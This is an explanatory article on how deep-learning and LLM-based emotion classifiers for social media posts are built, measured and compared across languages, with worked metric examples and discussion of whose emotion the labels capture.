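# Emotion classification of social media posts with deep learning and its reliability across cultures and languages

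## What does an emotion classifier for social media posts measure?

An emotion classifier is a computer model that assigns one or more emotion labels, such as joy, anger or sadness, to a text. It might label "they cancelled my flight AGAIN" as *anger* and "two more sleeps till the beach" as *joy*. Most current classifiers are deep-learning models, which are neural networks that learn from thousands of labelled posts which wording goes with which label. *The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (Klinger, 2026) reports a general model that labels more than a thousand texts a second on one consumer graphics card, or about a hundred million a day. Researchers count the labels to see, for instance, how much fear people voiced during an epidemic.

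Sentiment analysis is coarser than emotion classification and sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral, often to find out what people think of a product. It labels angry, frightened and grieving posts alike as negative. After a flood, two cities could produce the same share of negative posts even if people in one were mostly afraid and people in the other were mostly furious with the government. The psychologist Paul Ekman studied separate emotions for a similar reason. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) recalled that his findings on facial expressions had forced him to give up the belief that one scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough.

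### Label schemes

A classifier can return only the emotions on a list that someone wrote beforehand. The most common list is Ekman's six "basic" emotions: anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust and surprise. He regarded each as a family of related states that evolved to deal with recurring problems of life. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 154 papers and found Ekman's list the most influential, followed by the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight primary emotions, which add trust and anticipation to the same six. Macmillan's textbook diagram *A model of primary emotions* places similar emotions next to one another and opposites on opposite sides, and shows neighbours combining into mixtures.

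Neither psychologist developed his list to classify social media posts. Ekman's strongest evidence came from photographs and films of faces, and he thought it was weaker for surprise than for the other five emotions. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, points out that much of the theory behind basic emotions is now in doubt, including the claim that some emotions are universal. He still defends using categories such as joy and fear for text because people talk about their feelings in those words. That seems a sufficient reason to use them, but it doesn't show that six is the right number.

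The best-known dataset with a finer list of emotions is *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), which labels 58,000 English comments from the discussion site Reddit using 27 emotions plus a neutral category. Twelve of the 27 are positive, including gratitude, pride and relief, whereas Ekman's six include only one clearly positive emotion. The team settled the list by trial, dropping emotions such as boredom and calmness because annotators (the people who label texts) seldom chose them, confused them with other emotions or could not detect them in writing. It added disappointment and remorse, which annotators had asked for or which appeared in the comments. The list therefore partly reflects which emotions readers can recognize in Reddit comments, and a classifier trained on it has no label for boredom.

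Researchers often group the 27 labels into Ekman's six. In Demszky and colleagues' grouping, "anger" includes annoyance and disapproval, and "joy" includes every positive emotion, so a polite thank-you counts as joy. Klinger found 130 different original labels across the 48 collections of labelled texts in his hub. The percentages for anger in two studies may therefore measure rather different things.

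Designers also choose how many labels a post may carry. A single-label classifier assigns each post exactly one emotion, while a multi-label classifier can assign several or none. *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025) describes a single-label collection of tweets, CARER, in which each tweet is labelled with one of Plutchik's eight emotions. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) set a multi-label competition in more than 30 languages, *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, and asked entrants to mark each of six emotions as present (1) or absent (0).

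Whether a classifier assigns one label or several affects the counts. With single labels, the shares of all the categories must add up to 100%, so a rise in anger lowers the share of at least one other category, even if people express that emotion as often as before. With multiple labels, the shares can change independently. In GoEmotions, 83% of comments have only one label, and some researchers discard the rest. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) keeps 36,308 of the 43,410 training comments, discarding every comment with two or more labels.

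### Experienced, expressed and perceived emotion

"The emotion of a post" can refer to its author or to its readers. Mohammad distinguishes three meanings using the example of a tweet by someone called Sara. The experienced emotion is what Sara is feeling, the expressed emotion is what she is trying to convey, and the perceived emotion is what Li, who reads the tweet, thinks she is feeling.

Suppose Sara misses a promotion and writes: "guess who gets another year on the front desk 😂". She feels sad but doesn't want her colleagues' pity, so she makes a joke of it and expresses amusement. Li, who hardly knows her, takes the laughing face for sarcasm and concludes that she is angry. A classifier that labels the post *anger* matches Li's reading, but not what Sara felt or expressed. Whether that label is an error depends on which of these three emotions the researcher treats as correct.

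In most datasets, the emotion label comes from annotators who did not write the post. A classifier trained on these labels estimates perceived emotion. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025), a collection of datasets in 28 languages, defines this as what most people think the speaker might have felt. Readers often misjudge authors, so a classifier can estimate perceived emotion accurately and still be wrong about what Sara felt.

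The emotion people express in a post can also differ from the one they felt. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked native English speakers in the UK and Ireland to label the emotion an event had caused in them and then the emotion in the post they had written about it. The main emotion differed in about 10% of all posts, 2% of those expressing joy and 15% of those expressing disgust. Participants tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added new ones, which suggests that even a perfect count of expressed sadness would somewhat understate the sadness people felt. Participants supplied posts they remembered and were willing to share with researchers, so the gap in ordinary posting could well be larger.

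Mohammad concludes that no system should claim to determine a person's emotional state from what they write. At best, a system captures what the writer was trying to convey or what a reader perceives, and it often gets those wrong too.

### Why posts are hard to classify

Li got the emotion wrong because the post never mentions the promotion. Short posts often leave out a lot of context. The GoEmotions comments are 3 to 30 words and punctuation marks long, and the annotators saw each one without its author's name, the forum it came from or the comment it replied to. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis of the same comments which found that more labels fit when the context is missing. To measure how missing context affects a classifier, Bagdon and colleagues trained one model on the text of the posts and another on the writers' own descriptions of what had happened. On a scale from 0 to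 1, the first model scored 0.50 for recovering the expressed emotion and the second scored 0.60.

The wording of posts causes trouble of its own:

- **Slang and abbreviations.** One GoEmotions comment reads "Guilty of doing this tbph" and carries the label *remorse*. The last word stands for "to be perfectly honest", and a model that has rarely met it has to do without.
- **Emoji.** Berengueres and Castro (2017), in *Differences in Emoji Sentiment Perception between Readers and Writers*, used comments from some 4,000 employees of companies in Barcelona who also recorded how happy they were each day. Readers and writers agreed on 82% of emoji sentiment. Most of the disagreement concerned negative emoji, whose writers felt worse than readers supposed.
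- **Irony.** In GoEmotions "great" is the word most strongly tied to admiration. "Great, another cancelled train" contains it too.
- **Spelling.** People write "sooo happyyy" and "im fine.", and the stretched vowels or the curt full stop may carry most of the feeling.
- **Mixed languages.** Many bilingual people start a sentence in one language and finish it in another. Demszky and colleagues removed non-English comments from their data, so a model trained on it gets little practice with such posts.

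### Measuring the errors

Every classifier makes mistakes, so the number and kind of mistakes matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are angry according to the reference labels, which usually come from annotators. The classifier marks 70 of those 100 posts as angry, but also 90 of the other 900.

| | Classifier: angry | Classifier: not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry posts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
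| Other posts | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The *true positive rate*, or *recall*, is the share of angry posts that the classifier marks as angry (70 out of 100, or 0.70). The *false positive rate* is the share of other posts that it wrongly marks as angry (90 out of 900, or 0.10). *Precision* is the share of marked posts that really are angry (70 out of 160, or 0.44). Precision depends on both the classifier and how common angry posts are. If 300 of the thousand posts were angry and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, precision would be 0.75.

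The *F1 score* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.44 × 0.70 / (0.44 + 0.70) = 0.54

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by marking everything as angry. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, can be high even for a useless classifier. It is 88% in this example, but a classifier that never marks anything as angry would reach 90%.

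The bottom row of the table gives the figure that a study of public mood would publish. The classifier marks 160 posts as angry, so the *observed rate* of anger is 16%, while the *true rate* is 10%. The classifier misses 30% of the angry posts and wrongly marks only 10% of the others, but there are nine times as many others. The wrongly marked posts therefore outnumber the missed ones, and the observed rate is 60% higher than the true rate.

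Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the overstatement, which here is 0.70 / 0.44, or 1.6. By the same calculation, the model that Demszky and colleagues trained marked about 1.8 times as many comments as the annotators did for anger (recall 0.66, precision 0.36), but little more than a third as many for pride (recall 0.25, precision 0.67). One classifier can therefore overcount one emotion and undercount another in the same set of comments, and its F1 score doesn't show the direction of the error.

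*Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. The GoEmotions model scored 0.86 on gratitude and 0 on grief, for which it had very few examples, and its macro-F1 over all 28 labels was 0.46. With the labels grouped into Ekman's six emotions plus neutral, macro-F1 rose to 0.64. The coarser task is easier because labeling annoyance as anger no longer counts as a mistake, so scores from different label schemes are not comparable.

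*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. Researchers mostly use it to compare one annotator with another, but it works for a classifier and an annotator too. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the table, the classifier and the reference labels agree on 88% of posts. If the classifier had marked a random 16% of posts as angry, the two would have agreed on "angry" for 1.6% of posts (0.16 × 0.10) and on "not angry" for 75.6% (0.84 × 0.90), a total of 77.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or 0.47.

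Human annotators often disagree about which emotion a post expresses. In GoEmotions, kappa between two annotators was 0.75 for gratitude, 0.31 for anger and 0.10 for grief. Demszky and colleagues describe the agreement in their data as high, while *Emo Pillars* lists "rather low" agreement as a drawback of the dataset. The second description fits better, at least for anger. Anger is harder to identify than gratitude, which people can signal clearly by opening a post with "thanks".

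### Single posts and group totals

Some users of emotion classifiers act on individual posts, so each mistake affects a particular person. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues mention systems for detecting people at risk of self-harm, anxiety or stress, and others for handling customers' emails. At the precision in the table, more than half of the people marked as angry are not angry.

Others add up the labels and compare the totals of countries, language communities, or women and men, without examining individual posts. Mohammad considers such work on large groups more reliable than judgements about individuals because it uses far more data. More data reduces random error, but it does not close the gap between 16% and 10%. With a million posts and the same error rates, the classifier would still report 16%. The main concern here is comparisons of group totals, which are only as reliable as the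 assumption that the classifier errs in the same way on every group.

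## How is such a classifier built?

An emotion classifier turns a post into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a score for each emotion. To build one, developers collect posts, obtain emotion labels for them, and adjust the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Their choices in doing so affect how many posts the classifier marks as angry or sad.

### Collecting and cleaning posts

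Researchers mostly download posts through a platform's programming interface or copy them from its web pages with a script. For *Evolving Public Attitudes Towards the HPV Vaccine in China* (2025), Shi, Chen and colleagues collected 38,615 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo by searching for "HPV". They trained their classifier on other Weibo posts that earlier projects had labelled.

Training posts are rarely a fair sample of what people write. Demszky and colleagues removed the most offensive Reddit comments, then used a rough early classifier to guess the emotion in the rest. They discarded some comments with common emotions so that annotators would see more of the rare ones. Admiration was still 30 times as frequent as grief. A classifier tends to predict an emotion more readily if it was common in training, so such selection can affect later counts of emotions.

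Suppose someone writes "@maya last shift at the bakeryyyyy today, they made me a cake 🥹" and adds a link to a photo. User names and links carry little emotion, so developers delete them or replace them with a placeholder. In *SpanEmo*, Alhuzali and Ananiadou (2021) also lowercased tweets and standardized repeated letters. Lowercasing makes "I AM FINE" and "i am fine" identical, which loses some feeling.

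Older systems often deleted very common words too, and lists of such words often include "not". In GoEmotions, "not" is the word most closely tied to disapproval. Shi and colleagues kept only posts with enough words and dropped those made up entirely of emoticons. Emoticons can express emotion too, so the study's percentages describe only people who put their reaction into words.

### From words to scores

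The software then splits the post into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole, while a rare form such as "bakeryyy" might become "bakery" and "yy", so even unknown slang and misspellings get some representation. *#REVAL* (2023), a study of hashtag recommendation, describes a model for tweets whose software gives each token an ID number, adds markers at the start and end, cuts long posts at a fixed length and pads short ones.

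The model then looks up each token's *vector*, a list of 768 numbers in a typical small model. At first, "shift" has the same vector whether the post is about a job or a keyboard. Most current classifiers use a *transformer*, a network whose layers adjust each token's vector to its context. For every token, a layer computes how relevant each other token is, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to mix in information from the other tokens. After a dozen layers, the vector for "shift" also reflects "last" and "bakery".

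The post now has one vector per token, but the final layer needs a single vector for the whole post. *Pooling* produces it, either by averaging the token vectors or by taking the vector of the start marker, which has gathered information from all the tokens. The final layer multiplies each number in this vector **h** by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights **w**<sub>c</sub> and a constant b<sub>c</sub> for each emotion c:

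z<sub>c</sub> = **w**<sub>c</sub> · **h** + b<sub>c</sub>

Suppose that the bakery post gets scores of 2.0 for joy, −0.4 for sadness and −1.5 for anger. A single-label classifier converts them into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

p<sub>c</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>c</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>z<sub>C</sub></sup>)

C is the number of emotions. This gives 0.89 for joy, 0.08 for sadness and 0.03 for anger. The three add up to 1, so the high score for joy leaves little for sadness. A multi-label classifier uses the *sigmoid* function, which handles each emotion separately:

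p<sub>c</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z<sub>c</sub></sup>)

| Emotion | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sadness | −0.4 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Anger | −1.5 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

With the sigmoid, the same score gives a value for sadness that is five times higher, which seems more accurate for someone who is enjoying the cake but sorry to leave.

### Training

Before training, the weights in the final layer are random. A *loss function* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labels. Multi-label classifiers normally use *binary cross-entropy*:

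L = −(1/C) × Σ<sub>c</sub> [y<sub>c</sub> ln p<sub>c</sub> + (1 − y<sub>c</sub>) ln(1 − p<sub>c</sub>)]

y<sub>c</sub> is 1 if the post carries the label and 0 if it doesn't. If annotators marked the bakery post as joy and sadness, joy contributes 0.13 to the sum, sadness 0.91 and anger 0.20, and the loss is their average, 0.41. Sadness contributes most because the model gave this correct label a probability of only 0.40. The training software then changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. The push on each score is proportional to p<sub>c</sub> − y<sub>c</sub>, so here it raises the sadness score most and lowers the anger score a little. For single-label classifiers, the loss is −ln of the softmax probability of the correct label.

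The software repeats this for thousands of posts and goes through the whole collection several times. With too many passes, the model starts to memorize its training posts. Demszky and colleagues needed at least four passes and found that further ones made the model worse on new comments. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 20 passes but stopped once performance on separate posts had not improved for five passes in a row. They also trained each model three times from different random starting points. The best and worst runs differed by about 0.02 in macro-F1, so a smaller difference between two classifiers may be due to chance.

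### Rare emotions and thresholds

Some emotions are much rarer than others in the training data, a problem known as *class imbalance*. Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026), in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, used 1,090 labelled sentences, of which 371 expressed joy and only 27 anger. Their best ordinary multi-label model never predicted anger, fear or surprise, so a study using it would have reported that none of the reviewers were angry. For example, the model labelled "I hate telegram" as sadness.

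A common remedy is to penalize mistakes on rare emotions more heavily. For each emotion, Motger and colleagues multiplied the loss for sentences that have it by a weight. The weight is the number of sentences without the emotion divided by the number with it. Over their whole collection, it is about 39 for anger (1,063 / 27) and about 2 for joy. They also had large language models write extra reviews expressing rare emotions. Together, the two changes raised macro-F1 from 0.39 to 0.59.

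Weighting also inflates the probabilities a model assigns to rare emotions. If the real chance that a sentence is angry is q, and angry examples have weight w, a model that minimized the weighted loss perfectly would output wq / (wq + 1 − q). An average sentence in this collection has a 2.5% chance of being angry, but the model would output 50%. Real models only approximate this, but their outputs are still poor estimates of how likely an emotion is, and adding them up can greatly overstate how common rare emotions are.

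To turn probabilities into labels, developers choose a *threshold*. For the bakery post, a threshold of 0.5 yields joy alone, 0.3 yields joy and sadness, and 0.05 yields all three emotions. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. *Addressing Data Imbalance in Transformer-Based Multi-Label Emotion Detection with Weighted Loss* (2025) uses the customary 0.5 and assigns the highest-scoring emotion if none reaches it. This rule gives every post at least one label, so if the list has no neutral category, the classifier assigns an emotion even to a post that expresses none, such as a bus timetable.

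The usual threshold of 0.5 can fail badly on new data. A paper on a model called EmotionBERT, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also reports results for an ordinary classifier trained on Reddit comments and tested on a set of tweets. The same classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.14 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.54 with a threshold tuned separately for each emotion.

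Developers usually tune thresholds to get the best F1 score. Those thresholds may still give the wrong rate for an emotion, because the observed rate equals the true rate only when precision and recall are equal. Two teams could use the same model on the same posts and publish different rates of sadness because one set a lower threshold.

### From word lists to transformers

The simplest way to detect emotions, which needs no neural network, is to count how many words in a text appear on a list of angry words, a list of sad words and so on. Motger and colleagues mention a 2019 system that used such lists to label 52,705 app reviews with Ekman's six emotions. Anyone can check why a text got its label, but a plain count labels "not happy" as joy and misses emotions that people express without naming them.

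Recurrent and convolutional networks took account of word order. Li and Li (2023), in *Emotion recognition of social media users based on deep learning*, combined both types to sort Weibo comments into joy, anger and sadness. They used a dictionary to pick out emotional words and converted the words into vectors. A convolutional network then detected informative combinations of a few neighbouring words, and a recurrent network processed the sequence forwards and backwards to connect words further apart. The system reached an F1 of 0.89, compared with about 0.70 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, and 0.84 for either network alone. The task had only three emotions and no neutral comments, which made it much easier than GoEmotions, so the 0.89 is weak evidence of how well the system would classify ordinary posts.

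Those networks learned mostly from the labelled posts. BERT, a transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2018, first learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words, a stage called *pretraining*. To fill the gap in "they cancelled my flight and I was ___", a model has to learn something about how people react to cancelled flights. In the second stage, *fine-tuning*, developers add a final layer for the emotions and continue training on labelled posts. The GoEmotions model was a fine-tuned BERT. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.41 for a recurrent network that Demszky and colleagues trained on the same comments.

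Later models changed the pretraining. RoBERTa hides different words each time it processes a sentence, among other improvements. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 12,000 Weibo posts, divided equally among five emotions, and reached a macro-F1 of about 0.80. They had no neutral label, so even a plain announcement that a vaccine was on sale had to be labeled as joy, anger, fear, sadness or disgust.

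*BERTweet* (2020) applied RoBERTa's training procedure to 850 million English tweets, whereas the original BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia. The model outperformed RoBERTa on three tasks involving tweets, which suggests that training on slang and hashtags helps.

Alhuzali and Ananiadou's system, SpanEmo, changes both the input and the loss. It gives BERT the names of all the emotions along with the tweet, so the model can relate "joy" or "anger" directly to particular words. Its loss has a second term, which grows when a wrong emotion gets a probability close to or above that of a correct one. On English tweets, SpanEmo reached a macro-F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.52 for ordinary BERT. Most of the gain came from including the emotion names, since the system still scored 0.56 without the second term.

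### Large language models

Large language models (LLMs), such as GPT and Llama, are transformers that generate text, and they can label posts without being trained for the task. The user writes a *prompt* containing the post, a question about its emotion and the permitted answers. Adding a few labelled posts as examples usually helps, and all ten LLMs that Motger and colleagues tested did best with examples. In *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, Morozov, Mogilevskii and Shirnin (2025) chose the examples automatically by searching the training data for the posts most similar to the new one. They gave these examples to several LLMs and usually combined the answers by a weighted vote.

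The wording of the question and the order of the answers can affect the result. Piccolo and colleagues tested every system with four versions of the prompt. Macro-F1 typically varied by about 0.01 between versions for GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, and by 0.07 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B. The smaller model also chose the first answer on the list in about one case in three instead of one in four. Varying the order is therefore important with a small LLM, because otherwise the emotion at the top of the list will look too common.

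An LLM that replies "joy" gives no probability, so researchers have no threshold to adjust. With open models, they can read the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer. In September and October 2026, several companies also released "decision models", which return a probability for every option. OpenAI's version runs on GPT-6 Luna and matched that model's accuracy in about a fifth of the time.

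Developers can also fine-tune LLMs. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters (adjustable weights) outperformed GPT-4 at rating the strength of emotions in a text, for every emotion tested. For fear, fine-tuning raised agreement with the reference ratings from 58% to 80.5%. General knowledge of language evidently isn't enough to predict how a particular group of annotators uses a rating scale.

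### One model for many languages

Most labelled posts are in English, but multilingual models such as XLM-R make it possible to use those labels for posts in other languages. XLM-R was pretrained to fill in hidden words in text from about 100 languages. It uses one vocabulary of subword tokens and one set of weights for all of them, and it has too few weights to learn each language separately. Names, numbers, loanwords and emoji that occur in many languages also help to link them. As a result, "I miss my dog" and "extraño a mi perro" tend to get similar vectors.

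The shared vector space permits *cross-lingual transfer*. The final layer calculates the sadness score from the vector alone, so if a Spanish post has nearly the same vector as the sad English posts in the training data, it gets nearly the same score, even though nobody labelled any Spanish posts. In *XLM-T*, Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados (2021) continued pretraining XLM-R on millions of tweets in more than 30 languages, which adapts the shared space to how people write on social media.

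The match between languages is far from perfect. In Klinger's tests, models trained on English and applied to German, or the reverse, typically kept just under half the macro-F1 of a model trained on the target dataset. Models that moved between different kinds of English text, such as tweets and literature, kept only 55%, so much of the loss may have little to do with language. Similarly, Piccolo and colleagues found that the best training data for a test set was often the same collection in another language. For English tweets, for example, it was Spanish tweets about the same events. How people chose and labelled the posts seems to matter more than their language.

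Developers can also generate labelled posts in every language they need. For *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data*, Borisov (2026) created more than a million artificial texts in 23 languages and trained six multilingual models on them. The best model had a micro-F1 score (calculated by pooling all the labels) of 0.87 on artificial test texts. Real posts are harder to classify. Piccolo and colleagues tested a public model from Borisov's company on eight collections of real posts. This model, also trained on artificial texts in 23 languages, had a macro-F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.62 for XLM-EMO, an older multilingual model trained on existing emotion datasets.

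### When does a small model still beat an LLM?

In tests published in autumn 2026, small fine-tuned models and prompted LLMs scored about the same on the four most common emotions (joy, sadness, anger and fear), but on individual datasets either could score much higher than the other. The table compares their macro-F1 scores.

| Test | Small fine-tuned model | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Piccolo and colleagues: average of 10 datasets in 5 languages, 4 emotions | 0.72 | 0.71 |
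| GoEmotions only (24,802 training texts) | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| German part of BRIGHTER only (1,388 training texts) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Klinger: average of 39 test sets, 4 emotions | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Motger and colleagues: app reviews, 9 labels, fewer than 1,000 training texts | 0.39–0.59 | 0.64 |

The small model's large lead over the LLM was on GoEmotions, the dataset with by far the most training texts. The dataset's grouped "joy" label also covers every positive emotion. A fine-tuned model can learn this convention from the examples, but an LLM that uses only the everyday meaning of "joy" cannot. Either the amount of training data or the labeling convention could explain the lead, and Piccolo and colleagues couldn't tell which. If it was the convention, some of the LLM's "errors" may be sensible readings of the comments.

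Small models also did better outside the four common emotions. On the full set of labels in Klinger's hub, three large LLMs typically scored about 90% as high as the small model trained on each dataset. The gap was widest for posts with no emotion, where the LLMs' F1 was 0.17 to 0.26 lower. This is a serious weakness when counting emotions, because confusing neutral and emotional posts distorts the totals.

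All of this assumes that developers have a set of labelled posts from the source they want to study. When Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned small models on one dataset and tested them on another, the models scored 0.09 to 0.15 lower than GPT-6 Luna on average. A researcher with no suitable labels is usually better off using a strong LLM.

Small models remain much faster than large ones. In Klinger's tests, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, labelled about six texts a second on four data-centre processors. At that speed, labelling a million posts takes almost two days, while a small model on one consumer graphics card needs less than 15 minutes.

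The price gap between small models and prompted LLMs varies widely. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the cost of sorting a million texts by topic at $7 to $11 with small models and $463 to $2,702 with prompted LLMs. Piccolo and colleagues paid about $20 per million requests for GPT-6 Luna, which is probably less than the cost of having people label enough posts to train a small model.

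Results from prompted LLMs can also be harder to reproduce. When Piccolo and colleagues repeated their requests to GPT-6 Luna, about 5% of the answers changed. A company can replace or withdraw a commercial model at any time. Researchers can store and share a small model, so others can run it on the same posts and check the results.

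## Who decides which emotion a post expresses?

Developers train and test classifiers on labelled posts, so mistakes in the labels affect both the model and its score. The labels come from annotators who read the posts, from the people who wrote them, or from automatic cues such as hashtags and emoji. These sources can disagree about a single post. When Sara jokes about "another year on the front desk 😂", an annotator may choose anger, while Sara would report sadness. A program that treats the laughing face as a sign of joy would label the post *joy*.

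### Annotators, authors and hashtags

Most labels come from third-party annotators, because researchers can hire them in large numbers and give them any list of emotions. These labels record perceived emotion, and annotators tend to miss feelings that the author did not spell out. In WRIME, a collection of 43,200 Japanese posts, each post's author and three readers rated eight emotions on a scale from 0 to 3. According to *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022), a post's author often reports several emotions where readers see only one. In some posts, the author rated the anger at 3 and all three readers rated it at 0. A classifier trained on the readers' labels learns to treat such posts as free of anger.

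Authors know what happened and how they felt about it. Some platforms, such as the peer-support network TalkLife, let them attach a mood to a post as they write it, but researchers usually have to ask them. An author's answer is closer to experienced emotion if the question is "what did you feel?" and closer to expressed emotion if it is "what does your post express?".

Asking people which emotions their own posts express also has problems. In *Donate or Create?*, Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of collecting posts from native English speakers in the UK and Ireland. Some participants wrote a new post about an event that had made them feel a given emotion, some found an old post about such an event, and some submitted their five most recent posts with images. Joy was the strongest emotion in 79% of the recent posts and fear in only 2%. Collections that ask for equal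 numbers of joyful, fearful and disgusted posts therefore have a very different mix of emotions from an ordinary feed.

The posts written for the study were 51% longer than the real, recent posts, and their writers had chosen more intense and more typical events. A text classifier trained on posts written for the study had a macro-F1 of 0.58 on other such posts but only 0.42 on real ones. Real posts were harder to get because many people declined to share theirs, often for privacy reasons, and some had no post about the requested emotion. Those who took part may have settled for a post that fitted the requested label badly. Most of the real posts about anger, fear, disgust or surprise also carried another emotion.

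Researchers can use hashtags to label posts without asking anyone which emotion they express. They collect tweets that end in, say, #angry, use the hashtag as the label, and delete it from the text so that the model has to learn from the remaining words. The label records an emotion that the writer chose to express, but the remaining words may no longer express it. *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017) gives the example "Don't post my picture on FB #grrr", which is a plain request without the hashtag. Bagdon, Combs and colleagues point out that people who add such a hashtag have less need to show the emotion in other ways, so the remaining text may be unlike the posts of people who don't use hashtags.

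Estimates of how well hashtag labels work vary widely. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) cites a check in which 93% of the labels matched human judgement, but the researchers had kept only tweets that ended with the hashtag. In *Semi-supervised emotion lexicon expansion with label propagation and specialized word embeddings* (2017), 33 students read 825 tweets without their hashtags and chose among Ekman's six emotions. Measured against the hashtags, their F1 was only 0.41. Part of the gap may exist because guessing a missing tag is harder than confirming a plausible one. Some of the students were also not native English speakers. A neural network scored 0.56 on the same kind of tweets, probably in part because it had learned how common joy hashtags were (39% of the tweets).

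Irony is the other common problem. *On the Challenges of Sentiment Analysis for Dynamic Events* (2017) reports that during the 2016 US election, only 43% of tweets with Hillary Clinton's slogan #ImWithHer were positive about her, and 27% used it sarcastically. Emoticons and emoji seem safer than hashtags for telling positive posts from negative ones. *The emojification of sentiment on social media* (2021) compared them with manual labels and found few clear errors, all involving irony. Emoji are weaker evidence of how the writer felt. *Sentiment Perception of Readers and Writers in Emoji use* (2017) used comments by people who also recorded their daily happiness, and found that the pouting face 😡 accompanied the lowest happiness rating in little more than half of cases.

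### Can outsiders read an author's emotions?

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotion labels people gave their own posts with the labels outsiders gave them. The researchers recruited 123 social media users in the United States, spread over three age groups, two genders and three racial groups (Asian, Black and White). The participants uploaded screenshots of 729 of their posts, 44% of them text only, and ticked every emotion on the GoEmotions list that they believed each post expressed.

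Each post then went to six annotators. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these. Five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same screenshots. The team took a majority vote within each set of annotators and treated the authors' labels as correct. The table shows averages over all the emotions. The last column gives the result after the team merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups.

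| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who shared the author's traits | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People who differed from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Five LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

All these scores are low. Merging similar emotions raised agreement, but outsiders still often chose an emotion quite different from the author's. Cohen's kappa between authors and outsiders ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Agreement was best where the wording clearly signalled the emotion, as "thank you" does for gratitude. It was poor for posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism.

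People who shared the author's traits identified slightly more of the emotions the author had selected, a statistically significant difference, but they were no more precise. The study had only 33 to 66 posts from each combination of age, gender and race, too few to determine which shared trait matters. Telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race helped even less. F1 improved by a statistically significant amount, but the median per post stayed at 0.40.

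The LLMs identified half of the authors' emotions, while people identified about a quarter. This makes the LLMs better annotators by F1, but they also assigned an emotion to almost every post. Authors labelled 6.3% of their posts as neutral and people who shared their traits labelled 4.1% as neutral, but the LLMs labelled only 0.1% as neutral, or about one post. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. Anyone who plans to count emotional posts with an LLM should check how often it labels posts as neutral.

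Li and colleagues present their results as evidence of what post authors felt, but they asked them what their posts expressed, which may differ. Outsiders would probably be even worse at identifying what the authors felt.

Bagdon and colleagues compared felt and expressed emotion using Mult2EMo, a dataset that records the two separately. For the dataset, 1,101 people supplied 7,200 of their own posts with images, described the event behind each one, and rated both the emotions they had felt and those the post expressed. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers each guessed how the author would answer the same questions.

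Individual readers identified the main emotion the author had expressed with a macro-F1 of 0.47. They did best on sadness (0.60) and joy (0.58), and worst on surprise (0.35). A majority vote of the three readers scored 0.48, barely better than individual readers. When the team compared readers with one another instead of with the author, the score was 0.57. Readers evidently share some interpretations that the author would reject.

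In 78% of the wrong answers, the reader had not noticed the author's main emotion at all, even as a weaker secondary one. Readers' F1 was 0.25 lower on posts whose authors had felt one main emotion and expressed another, although readers only had to identify the expressed emotion.

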